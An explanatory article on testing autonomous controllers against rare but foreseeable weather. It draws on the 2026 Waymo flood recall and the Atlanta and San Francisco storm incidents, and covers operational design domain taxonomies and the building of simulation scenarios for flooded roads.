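# Testing autonomous controllers against rare but foreseeable weather and seasonal conditions

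## Controllers, weather regimes and why ordinary testing misses them

An autonomous controller is software that reads sensors and chooses actions for a physical system without waiting for a person to approve each one. Such controllers can steer cars, heat office blocks, balance power grids or open reservoir gates. Engineers may write the rules by hand, compute them by optimisation or train them from data. Most controllers work well on most days. Problems arise on the few days when a river floods, a road ices over or low sun blinds a camera, and engineers could have listed many of these conditions in advance. Testing against rare but foreseeable conditions means identifying them, recreating them and checking what the controller does.

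### The loop

A controller's actions change what it senses next. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, write this closed loop as three equations:

- z = h(ξ, env). The sensors turn the state of the system, ξ, and the environment, env, into a reading z.
- u = g(z). The controller g turns the reading into an action u.
- dξ/dt = f(ξ, u, env). The action and the environment together change the state, and the sensors read again.

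In their example, ξ holds a small car's position, heading, steering angle and speed, z is a laser scan of the track ahead, and u sets the acceleration and steering rate. A final check returns 1 if the car completed its task and 0 otherwise.

Weather affects this loop in two places. Fog and glare change h, which makes the readings worse, and ice changes f, so the same braking command slows the car less. The environment does not appear in g, so the controller gets information about the weather only through its sensors, which the same weather may be degrading.

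A cheaper kind of test, called open-loop, feeds the controller stored sensor data, usually from a human driver's trip, and compares its choices with the driver's. Suppose the driver slowed early for an icy bend. Shown the same images, the controller proposes a slightly higher speed at each step. Each proposal counts as a small error because the next image still comes from the driver's slow car. On a real road the excess speed would build up, and the car would reach the bend too fast and start to slide, producing camera views that the recording never contained. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, explains that open-loop tests score a controller in situations an expert got into, while closed-loop tests score it in situations it creates. Another survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), adds that stored data cannot measure how well a controller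 recovers from a mistake.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published open-loop and closed-loop scores. For seven driving systems, the distance between the planned path and the recorded human path had no significant correlation with the score in a simulator where other traffic reacts. UniAD had the smallest path error but came second to last in the simulator. Newer open-loop scores, which check each plan for collisions, lane departures and progress, predicted simulator results much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems (1 would mean identical rankings).

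Even so, the SafeDrive system fell from third place on stored scenes to fifth in the simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, since SafeDrive had the best collision and lane scores of the eight systems and the simulator penalises slow driving. That explanation is incomplete, because two systems that made less progress than SafeDrive on the stored scenes beat it in the simulator. Eight systems is also a small sample, and a good average ranking is little evidence of how a system would handle an icy bend.

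### Regimes, requirements and conflicts

A *regime* is a set of environmental conditions that occur together and last long enough to change what the controller can achieve. For a house with a heat pump, a regime would be a week of hard frost and strong wind rather than a draught from an open door. *Exposure* is the share of operating time spent in a regime, so one such week a year is an exposure of about 2%.

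The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the stated set of conditions for which the designers built the system. For the heat pump, it might include outdoor temperatures down to −15 °C. The term comes from automated driving, where an ODD can cover roads, traffic, time of day and weather. ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, distinguishes it from the operational domain, which is the set of conditions the system actually encounters. On a night of −18 °C, the heat pump is outside its ODD, but the family still needs heat.

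A *requirement* is a checkable statement of what the controller must do, such as "the living room stays above 18 °C". A second requirement might be "the house draws no more than 2 kilowatts between five and eight in the evening". On a mild evening the controller meets both. In the cold week 2 kilowatts may not produce enough heat, and then the controller has to break one requirement or the other. This is an *objective conflict*, a situation in which no available action meets all the requirements. A year of tests on mild evenings would produce a perfect record but no evidence about which requirement the controller gives up when the two conflict.

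### Rare, foreseeable and unknown

People often confuse *rare*, *foreseeable* and *unknown* conditions. A rare condition occurs infrequently, so a controller has little exposure to it. A foreseeable condition is in the records or could be deduced from them. An unknown condition is one that neither the records nor any reasoning from them had suggested. A total solar eclipse over a given solar farm is extremely rare but foreseeable, because astronomers can predict it to the second.

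Events that look surprising in local records are often less surprising when compared with records from similar places elsewhere. *Megafloods in Europe can be anticipated from observations in hydrologically similar catchments*, published in 2023, examined 510 floods since 2000 that were far larger than local records suggested. For each one, the researchers took only earlier floods from similar river catchments elsewhere in Europe and drew a curve above the largest of them. In 95.5% of cases, the later flood stayed below the curve. The July 2021 flood on the river Ahr in Germany, part of a disaster that killed almost 200 people, peaked at 0.80 cubic metres per second for each square kilometre of catchment. The curve for the Ahr was at 1.57, based on floods on rivers including the Timis in Romania and the Maritsa in Bulgaria.

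The curve is drawn so high that almost any flood would fall below it, and only about a tenth of the floods came close to it. A planner can use it to judge how large a flood could be, but not how likely a flood of that size is. This is still useful to testers, who can add a condition to their list before anyone has agreed on its probability.

Physics can extend the list beyond anything in the records. Lin and Emanuel (2015), in *Grey swan tropical cyclones*, use "grey swan" for a damaging storm that history alone would not predict but that physical knowledge combined with historical data can reveal. No one has recorded a tropical cyclone in the Persian Gulf, but Lin and Emanuel simulated thousands of storms in the region's observed climate and estimated that Dubai has about a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a cyclone surge of 4 metres or more. They contrast such storms with "black swans",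 which nobody predicts and to which people can only react and recover quickly. Testing in advance can do little about black swans, so the concern here is with conditions that are rare but foreseeable.

### The arithmetic of rarity

Hydrologists express an event's rarity as its *return period*, the average time between events of at least that size. The US Geological Survey's public guide *100 year flood* explains that a 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any year. A flood one year doesn't lower the chance of another the next, so two can come in consecutive years. Engineers use short records to estimate the water level that counts as a 100-year flood, and the estimate changes as new data arrive.

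A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of occurring in a given city each year, so the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. A company planning for that city alone might reasonably call the flood unlikely. If the company operates in twenty such cities for ten years, that makes 200 city-years, and if the floods are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. The company should therefore expect a flood in at least one of its cities, even though the risk in each city is unchanged.

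One weather system can soak many rivers, so the flood risks of real cities are not independent. Kemter, Merz and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Joint Trends in Flood Magnitudes and Spatial Extents Across Europe*, using records from 3,872 river stations. Around each station, they found the greatest distance within which at least half the stations had their highest flow of the year within a week of one another. This distance averaged 140 kilometres. At 95% of stations, larger floods tended to spread wider, though the link was statistically significant at only about half of them. Because the highest flow in most years is far below a 100-year flood, the results show a tendency but cannot supply the odds for twenty particular cities.

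A simple calculation shows what dependence does to the twenty-city figure:

| How the cities flood | Chance of at least one flood in ten years | Cities hit by each flood |
|---|---|---|
| Each on its own | 87% | 1 |
| In five groups of four | 39% | 4 |
| All together | 9.6% | 20 |

The expected number of flooded cities over the decade, counting repeats, is two in every row. Dependence between cities makes a decade without floods more likely, but it also means that when floods do come, they hit many more cities at once. A company that has seen no floods for ten years may have robust software, or it may operate in cities that share the same weather and have all been lucky.

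Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues at the UK's Met Office made a real calculation of this kind in *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate* (2017). Weather records for the current climate were short, so they used climate simulations that gave them over 100 times as many winters. South east England had a 7% chance each winter of at least one month wetter than the record for that month. The chance of a new record somewhere in four English regions was 34%. Four independent regions at 7% each would give only 25%, so the other regions must have higher risks than the south east. The simulations also contained months as wet as January 2014, when rainfall unprecedented in the observations led to widespread flooding. The figures come from a single climate model and assume a stable climate, so they are less precise than they may appear.

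Cities that run the same controller also share its defects. When Waymo recalled its robotaxi software over flooded roads, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) put the share of the 3,791 affected units with the defect at 100%. Separate floods in twenty cities can therefore all expose the same fault.

### Why miles and hours say little

Operators of test fleets report the distance driven, and operators of grid or building controllers report the hours run. Most of that distance and time is in ordinary conditions. A weather regime present 0.1% of the time occurs for less than nine hours in a year of continuous operation. If a fleet covers the same distance per hour in all weather, a million miles of driving includes about a thousand miles in that regime.

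Suppose a car's controller fails once per million miles in ordinary weather and once per thousand miles in a flood regime with 0.1% exposure. Its overall rate is only about two failures per million miles because so few of its miles are in floods, yet about half of its failures happen there. After a million miles, there is a 37% chance that a fleet will have had no flood failures, even if every mile is an independent trial. In fact the miles are not independent. The thousand flood miles may come from only two or three storms, which may not represent other floods. An operator that parks its cars in heavy rain will have even less flood data.

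The required mileage is large even without splitting it by weather. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than American drivers did. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If they could count only miles driven in a weather regime that occurs 0.1% of the time, they would take 12,500 years. Waiting for the weather is therefore a poor way to collect failure-free trials, however many a particular claim about the failure rate requires.

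### Several things get worse together

Rare weather is harder to test because it can cause several problems at once. The US Federal Highway Administration's *How Do Weather Events Impact Roads?* links precipitation alone to shorter visibility, lower friction and blocked lanes. In heavy rain, a car therefore has less visibility when it needs more room to stop, and the lane it would swerve into may be under water.

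A shared cause can also make a combination of rare conditions much more likely. Suppose poor visibility, poor grip and a blocked lane each occur 1% of the time. If they were independent, all three would coincide for about 32 seconds a year, and an engineer might reasonably never test the combination. If the same storms cause all three, they coincide for up to 88 hours a year.

Weather can raise demand on a system while reducing its capacity. FHWA's *Road Weather Management Program* reports that speeds on main roads with traffic signals drop by 10 to 25% on wet pavement and by 30 to 40% in snow or slush. A hurricane can also make a whole city evacuate at once, and FHWA's *Road Weather Management* warns that mass evacuations cause gridlock. A cold snap similarly raises the heat a house needs while reducing the heat an air-source heat pump can deliver.

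Bad weather can also leave fewer people free to help. Kemter and colleagues point out that a flood covering a large region can overtax emergency services, because many places need them at the same time. A robotaxi company's support staff could be overloaded in the same way. Ten people can look after a large fleet on a dry day, when cars seldom need help, but not when sixty cars stop at the edge of the water within the same half hour. A test that makes the road slippery but keeps the cameras clear, the traffic sparse and a helper available gives the controller an easy fallback that it may not have in a real storm.

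## The robotaxi that drove into a flood: the Waymo recall of 2026

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove onto a flooded road. The water washed it into Salado Creek, as Navarro and Clayton (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*. Nobody was hurt. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had opened in the city only in February, serving an area of 60 square miles. After the incident, the company had to describe the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, so this failure is better documented in public than most.

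### What Waymo told the regulator

The road had a 40 mph speed limit. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo wrote that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The same day, Waymo restricted its cars at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. Its Safety Board reviewed the event on 24 April and decided on a recall.

Sources give different dates for the filing. The published report lists its submission date as 6 May. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), gives 1 May, and The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) gives 30 April.

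Waymo described the defect narrowly, saying that on "higher speed roadways" the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. Waymo did not define a higher-speed road, and the only example in the filing is the 40 mph road in San Antonio. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- or sixth-generation driving system, some of them in production since March 2022.

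Waymo owns the whole fleet and had applied an interim remedy to every car on 20 April, before it decided on the recall, so no car had to go to a workshop. The remedy narrowed the operational design domain through weather-related controls on when and where the cars run and changes to their maps. Waymo described no change to what a car does once it reaches a flooded lane, so a car that encountered a flood despite the restrictions might still slow down and drive in.

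### The choice at the water's edge

According to Waymo, the sensor readings in San Antonio were good enough to reveal the danger, but the controller chose the wrong action. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether it could detect floodwater.

Slowing down is a sensible first response because it gives the sensors more time to scan the water. But it isn't enough if the car reaches the edge without determining whether the road is passable and drives on. A tester therefore has to run the scenario until the car has stopped, turned away or entered the water, because ending the run when the car brakes would miss this failure.

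Stopping has its own risk on a fast road. Suppose a human driver following the robotaxi takes 1.5 seconds to react and can brake at 4 metres per second squared on wet asphalt. She needs about 23 metres to stop from 20 mph and about 67 metres from 40 mph. If heavy rain lets her see only 50 metres ahead, she can stop behind a stationary robotaxi from 20 mph, but from 40 mph she is still travelling at about 26 mph when she hits it. These numbers are invented and don't explain what happened in San Antonio, but they show why "always stop for water" is not an obviously safe rule.

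A fleet of stopped cars can also block city traffic. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars froze during a large power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 and caused traffic jams. Waymo had programmed them to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car would occasionally request confirmation before moving. The company said its cars had handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, so hesitation at only some of the signals was enough to cause the jams.

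Whether the San Antonio incident was an objective conflict depends on facts that Waymo did not put in the filing. If another vehicle was close behind and the road had no shoulder, every available action may have broken some requirement, and how the engineers had ranked those requirements would matter a great deal. If the road was empty, the car could have stopped, and driving into the water was an ordinary error. One scenario with no traffic would expose that error, but exposing the conflict would take many runs with different water depths and different gaps to the vehicle behind.

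In the filing, Waymo also left the cause field blank and did not say which flood scenarios it had tested before 20 April. An outsider can't tell whether Waymo had never tested a flooded 40 mph road, had tested one in different circumstances, or had seen this behaviour and judged it acceptable. Each possibility would call for a different correction to the test programme.

There is much less doubt that Waymo could have foreseen the hazard. It suspended its San Francisco service on Christmas Day 2025 because of a flash flood warning (Small, 2025, *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*). Earlier in April 2026, another empty Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater, also in San Antonio, near McCullough Avenue. Navarro and Clayton mention that car, but Waymo's chronology for the regulator begins with the 20 April event.

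### Atlanta, thirty days later

A restriction on operating in floods works only if a person or software recognises flood conditions before the cars are in them. A storm over Atlanta tested this on 20 May.

A weather station in the Old Fourth Ward district measured 4.27 inches (108 millimetres) of rain in two hours, according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026). The times below come from that article, the running log in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta flash flood warning*, the National Weather Service's *Flash Flood Warning* (2026) and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

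| Time on 20 May | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3:50 pm | Start of the two hours in which the station measured 4.27 inches |
| 4:49 pm | Local television reports a strong, nearly stationary thunderstorm over the city |
| 5:16 pm | The National Weather Service issues a flash flood warning |
| Just before 5:30 pm | Flooding closes every lane of the downtown interstate |
| 6:10 pm | The fire department reports four vehicles caught by rising water there |

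An empty Waymo car got stuck in the water. The company said this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's other internal triggers had taken effect (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*). The news accounts don't give the time the car entered the water, so this claim can't be checked against the 5:16 warning.

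Even if Waymo is right, that only partly excuses it, because a warning at 5:16 would have been late for many cars. A robotaxi that set off at 5:15 on a 20-minute trip would still have been driving when the interstate closed. A restriction works only if cars already out have time to finish their trips or find somewhere safe, and in Atlanta the official warning left less than 15 minutes.

Waymo could have acted on earlier signs, such as the 4:49 report of a storm that was barely moving. But acting on every strong thunderstorm would mean suspending the service on many afternoons when no street floods. The company told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that official alerts are just one input to its weather monitoring. It did not say what the other inputs were or how early they should have prompted it to act.

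Rainfall is also an imperfect guide to water on the road. According to the official warning, 1 to 1.5 inches of rain had fallen so far across the warned area, while AccuWeather reported a radar estimate of more than 4 inches by the end in one small spot. Waymo (2022) noted, when introducing its own weather map, that weather stations are typically at airports and may not reflect conditions on the streets where its cars drive. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution later reported that much of the highway flooding in Atlanta came from drains that had clogged with debris during a dry spell, so the same rain might have left those lanes open if the drains had been clean.

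Roads can also flood without rain. The newspaper asked Waymo how a car would respond to a road flooded by, for example, a burst water main, but Waymo did not answer. A control that relies on weather data could not detect such a flood, so the car's own choice of action would be the only protection.

### Three times into the water

The most detailed account of the Atlanta storm comes from Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at The Atlanta Journal-Constitution who took a Waymo home. The trip should have taken 20 minutes but took two and a half hours, and the car got stuck three times.

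The first time, the car pulled into a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety, and a Waymo agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road near Morehouse College, at normal speed by the passenger's account, and sat there for five to ten minutes before getting out by itself. The third time, it came to water under a bridge. Cars in the left lane were getting through fairly easily, but the robotaxi took the right lane, where the water was deeper, and an agent again had to reverse it. The app estimated that roadside help would take 54 minutes, but a car with a human driver picked her up in about 20.

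The car park matters most for testing. Pulling over is the usual fallback when a driving system runs into trouble, but here it put the car in the water. The car would have passed a test that defined success as leaving the road. The test scenario has to include the planned stopping place, with its own water level.

The second entry may also be a different fault from the one in San Antonio, where the car detected the water and slowed. Knudsen thought her car hadn't sensed the water, and she told a television station that it hadn't slowed as much as she expected, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. But a passenger can't see what the sensors detected, and slight braking is hard to judge from the back seat. Only the car's logs could show whether it failed to detect the water or detected it and chose the wrong action, and the two faults need different tests. The recall's wording also refers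 to higher-speed roads, so it may not cover a car park.

Waymo's statement about the empty car, quoted by Quartz (2026), is similarly ambiguous. It said the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped", which could mean that it stopped before the water or in it. The recall calls for the first, and the second is a failure. AccuWeather described videos of a Waymo stalled on North Avenue with water up to its headlights. Both kinds of stop would satisfy the requirement "the car stops when it detects a flood", so the requirement also needs to specify where the car stops.

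Traffic cameras showed human drivers also driving into the water on the interstate and getting stuck, and one ended up on the roof of the car. Waymo said that only one of its vehicles needed recovery and that a "handful" of others were temporarily held up. The Atlanta evidence can't show whether the robotaxis did better or worse than people, because it doesn't include how many cars each group had on flooded streets.

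### Suspending the service

Waymo suspended its Atlanta service after the storm. On 22 May it also announced pauses in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio because severe weather was forecast, not because its cars had driven into more floods there, according to The Washington Times. Atlanta service resumed on 27 May, and Waymo said it had resumed service in all the paused cities, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Forecasters still expected the wet weather over Georgia to last until early the following week.

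The next well-documented failure came in San Francisco on 18 November. This time Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced the number of cars on the road, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) in The Machine Record, a register compiled from press reports. But one car blocked a flooded intersection at Oak and Cole Streets, and another broke down at Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo paused the service at about 11 am. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several cars had caused traffic jams by then.

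Reducing a fleet lowers the number of cars that can meet a flood, but not the risk to each car still driving. If Waymo had halved its fleet that morning, the expected number of strandings would have fallen by roughly half. Waymo has not said how large the reduction was. Recognising the regime was therefore only part of the problem in November. Waymo knew the storm was coming and still had to decide how bad the forecast must be before it takes every car off the road.

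Five days later, Waymo acted sooner, pausing its Bay Area service from 4 am on 23 November, ahead of forecast storms and unusually high tides, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported. City officials had already asked people to avoid unnecessary travel. A full pause is the surest way to keep the cars out of floods, but it leaves riders without the service, in this case at the start of Thanksgiving week. It also doesn't show whether the cars have got better at handling water.

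### The missing final remedy

As of early December 2026, Waymo does not appear to have published a final remedy for the flood recall. It wrote in its May filing that it was still developing one. On 11 May NHTSA told the company to describe the remedy in an amended report, but no such report seems to be public. Waymo may have changed its software since then. It said after the Atlanta storm that its engineers were working on updates, but it has not publicly identified any of them as the remedy.

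Waymo's recall over motorway construction zones moved much faster. Waymo decided on it on 8 June, began updating the software on 16 June and finished by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company also left the cause field blank in this report, but it described the defect more usefully, saying that the cars were wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The new software improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the cars slow down when they might be in such a zone. A tester could build scenarios for each of those changes. For floods, Waymo has published what the cars did wrong and the limits on where they may drive, but it has not published a change to the controller that outsiders could test.

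A published software remedy doesn't rule out further recalls. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo recalled its fleet again in November, partly because cars had entered closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put the number of vehicles at 4,488, about 18% more than in the flood recall.

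## Describing operating conditions and turning them into test scenarios

A tester recreating the fault behind Waymo's flood recall has to choose a speed, water depth, rainfall rate and light level. These choices determine which failures the test can find, so engineers have developed standard ways to describe conditions and turn them into tests.

Andreas Richter, an engineer at Volkswagen, said at a 2026 seminar that the industry is not always clear about the terms "ODD", "taxonomy", "service area" and "scenarios", ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported. A taxonomy is a list of attributes that anyone can use, such as rainfall and road surface. An ODD sets limits on those attributes for one system, such as "rain up to 10 millimetres an hour". A service area is a geographic area. A scenario adds behaviour, such as a car driving towards a flooded dip with another car following it.

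### Writing the conditions down

The main international taxonomy of operating conditions for automated driving is ISO 34503, published as ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023). It grew out of a British specification, PAS 1883, which Khastgir set out in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). Both divide conditions into scenery (roads, junctions, buildings), environmental conditions (weather, light, radio links) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). PAS 1883 has since become a guide to applying the ISO standard, according to BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025).

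The 2020 version gives these descriptions for weather, light and road surface:

| Condition | How an engineer describes it |
|---|---|
| Rain (mm per hour) | Light: under 2.5; moderate: 2.5–7.6; heavy: 7.6–50; violent: 50–100; cloudburst: over 100 |
| Snowfall | Light: visibility over 1 km; moderate: 0.5–1 km; heavy: under 0.5 km |
| Fog | The distance in metres over which the air cuts a light beam to 5% of its strength |
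| Light | Day: over 2,000 lux; night: under 1 lux; low ambient light: anything between |
| Sun | Height above the horizon in degrees; in front, behind, left or right |
| Road surface | Icy, flooded, standing water, snow, wet, mirage or contaminated (by leaves or oil, for example) |

The class assigned to rainfall depends on the period over which it is measured. The Atlanta weather station recorded 108 millimetres in two hours, an average of 54 millimetres an hour, which counts as violent rain. If nearly all of it had fallen in one of those hours, that hour would have counted as a cloudburst. Khastgir therefore requires anyone writing an ODD to state the period and area over which rainfall is averaged, and warns that the rain at the vehicle's position may be much heavier.

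Visibility has a similar weakness. It describes what human eyes can see, so it applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. Radar may work well in fog that is too thick for a camera.

PAS 1883 divides road surface conditions into categories but has no scale for depth. In one of its examples, a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, the checklist allows standing water in "small depths only", while the written version of the same ODD allows standing water without limiting its depth. A tester could not determine from either version whether the vehicle should enter water 8 centimetres deep.

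Under ISO's rules for using the taxonomy, allowing a broad attribute also allows everything beneath it, so an ODD that permits "rain" without further detail includes cloudbursts. Attributes can depend on each other, so a system might be limited to 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. A limit can also include a duration, such as no more than two minutes of heavy rain. The standard calls for tests inside the ODD, outside it and across its boundary, because a system that drives safely in light rain may still react badly when the rain becomes heavy.

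### Making the description readable by software

An operational design domain (ODD) written in prose is hard to compare with thousands of test records. ASAM released OpenODD 1.0.0 in April 2025 so that engineers could store an ODD as data. They can write it in a spreadsheet, in YAML (plain text made of names and values) or in the language of OpenSCENARIO, ASAM's standard for describing scenarios. Software can then check whether a test lies inside the ODD.

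In an earlier concept paper for OpenODD, ASAM gave an example rule that defines heavy rain as more than 5 millimetres an hour with drops wider than 1 millimetre. PAS 1883 puts the threshold at 7.6 millimetres an hour. Rain of 6 millimetres an hour could therefore be heavy in one company's tests and moderate in another's, and a reader could see the difference only from the numbers.

Authors must also decide how to treat conditions that an ODD does not mention. These conditions count as part of the ODD in *permissive* mode and as outside it in *restrictive* mode. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which extends the idea to farm machinery, explains that an author can set the mode for the whole ODD or for single attributes. Restrictive mode is safer for weather because the vehicle then stays parked in any condition the author forgot to list.

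*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates a YAML description into logical formulas. A solver, a program that searches for values that make all the formulas true, then checks the current situation against the ODD. In the paper's example, a parking assistant supports spaces longer than 12 metres on a curve, except those that are covered by a puddle or snow and lie on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. Given a 13-metre curved space on a snow-covered shoulder, the solver correctly finds that it lies outside the ODD.

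If the surface changes from "snow_covered" to "flooded", the exception no longer applies because it covers only puddles and snow, and the formulas would let the assistant park in a flood. The solver would have correctly checked the situation against rules that omit floods.

Better templates can prevent some omissions. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) presents ISO 34503 as a template in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. The template has a default lane width and rejects widths outside 2.7 to 3.2 metres. It has no default for the direction of travel, so users must state which side of the road the vehicle uses. If a template had no default for water depth, users would have to choose a limit.

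Engineers can also divide an ODD into very small ones, called micro-ODDs, and test each thoroughly. A shunting locomotive suits this approach because it moves only along its track. Plain cubes of different sizes can stand in for all the objects that might block the way, and each test ends in either a safe stop or a crash. Weather is harder to divide. During a storm, a car can go from moderate rain to heavy rain to a flooded road in ten minutes, and separate tests of the three conditions would miss the transitions between them.

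### Finding the conditions that expose a weakness

An operational design domain (ODD) shows which conditions a system should handle but not which ones it is likely to handle badly. The standard ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns dangers that arise when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough. A *triggering condition* is a circumstance that exposes such a weakness in the design.

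Low sun is a simple case. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* points out that a vehicle's cameras may work poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles. Suppose a camera loses sight of a pedestrian in the glare and the car does not brake, even though none of its parts are broken. The sun is the triggering condition, and the limited range of brightness the camera can handle is the weakness.

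In *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a dissertation written in collaboration with Volkswagen, Zhu (2025) sorts difficult conditions by whether they come from the presence or absence of something, its behaviour, or an interaction between several things. On a wet road, those might be a missing lane marking, water that rises as the car approaches, and a streetlight whose reflection hides the water's edge. Someone working through a taxonomy line by line would probably find the missing marking but could easily miss the reflection, because neither the streetlight nor the water is a problem alone.

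In Zhu's method for finding such conditions, experts in workshops describe a driving scenario, list the dangerous manoeuvres the car could make in it, and then ask what in the surroundings could cause each one. For a car approaching a flooded dip, one dangerous manoeuvre is to keep driving. The car might do this because the water looks like wet asphalt, or because a taller vehicle has just driven through safely. Another is to brake hard for a harmless puddle, which the car might do if spray looked like a solid object. Starting from the manoeuvres leads the experts to both errors, whereas starting from a list of bad weather might lead them only to the first.

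Zhu also uses records of *disengagements*, the moments in test drives when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. Software corrects the car's record for missed and falsely detected objects, then reconstructs the scene from it. This can reveal conditions that no expert thought of, but only if the cars were driving in them. A company that parks its test cars during floods will therefore depend on the workshops for flood scenarios.

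### From a sentence to a single test

A triggering condition still has to become something a simulator can run. ISO names four levels of detail for scenarios:

- A *functional* scenario is in ordinary words: "At night, in heavy rain, a car approaches a dip in a 40 mph road that may be flooded, and another car follows."
- An *abstract* scenario expresses the same relationships formally, for example that the second car is behind the first in the same lane.
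- A *logical* scenario gives each variable a range, such as 10 to 100 millimetres of rain an hour.
- A *concrete* scenario gives each variable one value, so a simulator can run it.

A scenario's level of abstraction affects who is responsible for finding the hard cases. DGITM, the French government's transport directorate, argues in *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024) that regulators should list functional or logical scenarios and leave concrete ones to manufacturers. If a regulator published one concrete flood scenario, with 20 centimetres of water and no traffic, a manufacturer could pass that test and consider flooding covered. With a functional scenario, the manufacturer has to justify its choice of the most severe versions.

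Engineers also need to know which parts of a scenario to change. The German research project PEGASUS sorted them into layers, and *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) lists six: the road, traffic infrastructure, temporary changes such as roadworks, objects such as cars and animals, the environment, and digital information. Weather and light belong to the fifth layer. The sixth includes digital maps and messages from other vehicles or the roadside, according to *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021).

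Weather's effects extend beyond the fifth layer. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (2020) puts wet and icy roads there but places a traffic cone blown along by the wind in the fourth layer, with the other moving objects. A flood spans four layers. The rain is in layer five, the dip that collects it is in layer one, a floating rubbish bin is in layer four and a flood alert sent to the car is in layer six. A tester who increases only the rain will therefore get a wet road but no flood.

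### A flooded road at night

This example uses invented numbers for the flood scenario above. Suppose 5,000 square metres of paved ground slope towards a dip of 500 square metres, so each millimetre of rain adds 10 millimetres of water to the dip. A clean drain can lower the water by 400 millimetres an hour, and debris reduces that rate. Once the water is 600 millimetres deep, it spills over the edge.

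With rainfall R in millimetres an hour, t hours since the storm began and a blocked share b of the drain, the depth in millimetres is:

h = (10R − 400(1 − b)) × t, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 600.

The formula assumes steady rain and a dip with a flat bottom and straight sides. The logical scenario then looks like this:

| Variable | Range or rule |
|---|---|
| Rainfall, R | 10 to 100 mm per hour |
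| Time since the storm began, t | 0 to 2 hours |
| Blocked share of the drain, b | 0 to 0.9 |
| Water depth, h | From the formula |
| Visibility | 160 metres, less 1 metre for each mm per hour of rain |
| Street lights | On or off |
| Following car | 1 to 4 seconds behind |

The other variables determine the water depth and the visibility, so the tester does not choose them. When rain falls at 60 millimetres an hour, the water in a dip with a clean drain is 10 centimetres deep after half an hour and 20 centimetres deep after an hour. If the drain is half blocked, these depths double to 20 and 40 centimetres. A concrete scenario might use the 40-centimetre depth, with visibility of 100 metres, the street lights off and the other car two seconds behind.

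Ten values for each of rainfall, time, blockage and following distance, with the lights on or off, would give 20,000 concrete scenarios. At a minute each, a simulator would take two weeks to run them. That is feasible for one dip in the road, but not for every road in a city, so testers have to decide how severe the sampled conditions should be and how much of the range to cover.

Scenic, a programming language for describing such scenes, lets a tester write the whole logical scenario once and draw concrete ones from it. In *VERIFAI*, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) used it to recreate a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a driver turning left hit an autonomous car going straight. Stopped traffic had hidden the two cars from each other. Their program placed one stopped car up to half a metre to either side of the centre of its lane and another 5 to 8 metres behind it. They simulated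 many variations to work out how early the autonomous car would need a warning from the junction to avoid the crash.

The water in the flooded dip takes only a few lines:

```
rain = Range(10, 100)      # mm per hour
hours = Range(0, 2)        # since the storm began
blocked = Range(0, 0.9)    # share of the drain
rise = 10 * rain - 400 * (1 - blocked)
depth = min(600, max(0, rise * hours))    # mm
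require depth >= 50
param waterDepth = depth
```

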